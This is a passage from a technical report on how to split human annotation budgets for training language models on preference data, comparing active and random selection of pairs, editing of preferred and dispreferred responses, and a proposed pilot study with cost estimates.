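The gradients show how changes to the model's parameters would alter each response's reward. The matrix V records the directions that earlier labels covered, so the method gives priority to pairs that would teach the model something new. With 50 labels per round, it produced higher average rewards than random selection on three models with two to seven billion parameters. The advantage tended to shrink with larger models. A reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

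They also fine-tuned one model on two different sets of demonstrations, then trained both versions on each of the same three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. A list of pairs worth labelling or responses worth editing may therefore be out of date once the model changes.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection on four models of up to seven billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes make training more stable. With Gemma-2B on a harmlessness task, random selection reduced general accuracy by about 10 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

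Their result is consistent with the success of small margins, because their method chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. Selecting large margins had already done worse than random selection in the small-margin experiment. Lin and colleagues found that a method favouring large reward differences also did worse than random selection on Llama 2. Together, the three studies give good reason to avoid large predicted margins, but only limited evidence for any particular alternative.

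The extra computing time is a weak objection to active selection when people do the labelling. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of training at no more than $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human label. Twenty times that computing cost would still be under a cent, so even a very small improvement could pay for active selection. Random choice is still a sensible default because there may be no improvement.

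### Which responses should people edit?

None of these methods was designed to choose responses for editing. A pair can be informative to label even if neither response needs correcting. For editing, the equal-return rule suggests starting with the responses that would improve most per minute. Raising a response from 2 to 8 in 20 minutes would gain 0.3 points per minute, while raising one from 6 to 8 in four minutes would gain 0.5, so the second response would come first.

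By that measure, NVIDIA's policy of editing responses of middling quality makes sense. But the measure treats every point as equally useful for training. If the model can already write an 8 for similar prompts, improving the second response may teach it almost nothing. Correcting the first may be worth the extra time if the data contains no other good answer to that kind of prompt. This is the argument for Baichuan's policy of editing when every response is poor.

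When a team collects data over several rounds, the division of prompts among rounds also matters. The small-margin study divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds in different ways. GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers to a reference 13.5% of the time when the number of prompts per round fell from 15,000 to 5,000, 13.1% when it stayed constant, and 12.1% when it rose. The scorer that had supplied the labels slightly favoured the constant schedule. Increasing the number was worst by both measures, perhaps because a larger first round produces a better model, which then generates better responses to label in the next round.

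Editing early has a drawback because a new model's output can be better than the corrected output of an earlier one, as Amazon found with old translations. A team could do more of its labelling in the early rounds but keep some editing hours for faults that remain in the latest model.

### How the model, the expertise and AI revision change the answer

The case for spending most of the budget on improving preferred responses is clearest when the starting model is weak, because annotators can improve most of its drafts. If nearly every sentence in the drafts needs correcting, though, writing an answer from scratch may be quicker.

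With a strong model, finding a flawed answer can take longer than correcting it. Suppose 90% of answers are already acceptable, checking an answer takes two minutes, and correcting a flawed one takes 12. An annotator would then spend an average of 20 minutes finding each flawed answer, so better fault detection would be worth more than faster editing. If annotators can't write better answers than the model, none of the budget should go to improving preferred responses, although people may still be able to say which of two answers is better.

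When expertise is scarce, experts' hours need a separate budget. A hospital might have 20 hours from doctors and 200 from other annotators, and it can't exchange one for the other. Each group then has its own value of λ, and an hour from a doctor is probably worth far more. At StepFun's mean time, the doctors could rewrite about 100 answers in 20 hours. If other annotators or a model wrote the corrections, the doctors could check 600 at two minutes each. Any time they spent checking planted errors, such as wrong drug doses, would come out of the same 20 hours.

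AI revision reduces the cost of improving a response, but people still have to guide and check it. At the speeds CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, 100 hours would cover about 859 plain comparisons of long responses, or 791 with the good and bad passages marked. A model could use those marks as instructions for revising up to 791 responses, which is a very good return for giving up 68 comparisons if the revisions are reliable. If a person has to spend another five minutes checking each revision, 100 hours would cover only about 477 responses.

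### A pilot to measure the returns

In their experiments on splitting a budget between demonstrations and preference data, Raghavendra et al. and Wang et al. both relied mainly on five splits. Wang et al. found that a finer grid gave similar results on the two tasks they checked, and that the range of nearly optimal splits widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to preference data. A pilot for dividing a budget between improving preferred responses and rewriting dispreferred ones could likewise begin with a few widely spaced splits.

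The return formula separates what the pilot has to measure. People determine how long an edit takes and how much it improves or worsens a response (c and q). Training determines how much the model gains from the change in quality (s). Training needs thousands of pairs, but timing doesn't, so the team can study them separately:

1. Draw prompts from the requests the model will actually receive, and have a language model build four versions of the same 5,000 pairs: unchanged, with better preferred responses, with worse dispreferred responses, and with both changes.
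2. Train a small model at least three times on each version, using the loss planned for the real project. Include a fifth dataset with additional unedited pairs to measure the value of labelling more.
3. Have annotators improve 60 preferred responses and rewrite 60 dispreferred ones under written instructions. Rotate people and prompts between the tasks, as StepFun did, and record the time for every item, including checks and repeated work.
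4. Ask people who don't know which version is which to score the responses before and after editing, using the same scale as for the training datasets.
5. Calculate the return per hour for each activity, then repeat the training with half the edits to see whether the second half adds less than the first.

The version with both changes shows whether the benefits of the two kinds of editing add up or overlap. Annotators also need instructions on which kind of rewrite to use for the dispreferred responses. Near misses would need their own dataset, because their value doesn't come from a lower quality score.

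Using at least 5,000 pairs matters because Wang and colleagues got erratic results with fewer. At their highest estimate of computing costs, training an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on 5,000 pairs would cost about $1.50. Thirty runs would therefore cost about $45, less than three hours of an annotator's time at $20 an hour. The human work would take about 24 hours, plus time for scoring, if both kinds of edit took as long as StepFun's corrections.

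Testing the trained models could cost more than training them. Human judges would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that wins 60% of the time, and about 780 for one that wins 55%. At 419 seconds per comparison, these would take 23 and 91 hours. Automatic judges are cheaper, but Oh and colleagues saw models win more than 90% of comparisons under a weak reward model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. The pilot should therefore test existing abilities as well as compare answers.

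Its main weakness is the assumption that human edits affect training in the same way as a language model's edits. A team planning to spend thousands of hours should test this on a small set of human edits first. The experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues included 277 full rewrites, and making that many corrections would take about 55 hours.

In their politeness study, Dong and colleagues also used 1,000 fully labelled requests to plan the mix of labels for the rest, then left them out of the final estimate. An annotation team can instead recover some of the cost of its pilot by adding the human-edited pairs to the training data.

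A team with only 100 hours should keep its pilot short. It can time about ten edits of each kind, which would take four hours at most, and compare the time ratio with the break-even figures from Pan and colleagues. If the ratio is below two or above ten, nearly all of those figures lead to the same choice. Between two and ten, the two kinds of edit may offer similar returns, and choosing the wrong one would probably do little harm.
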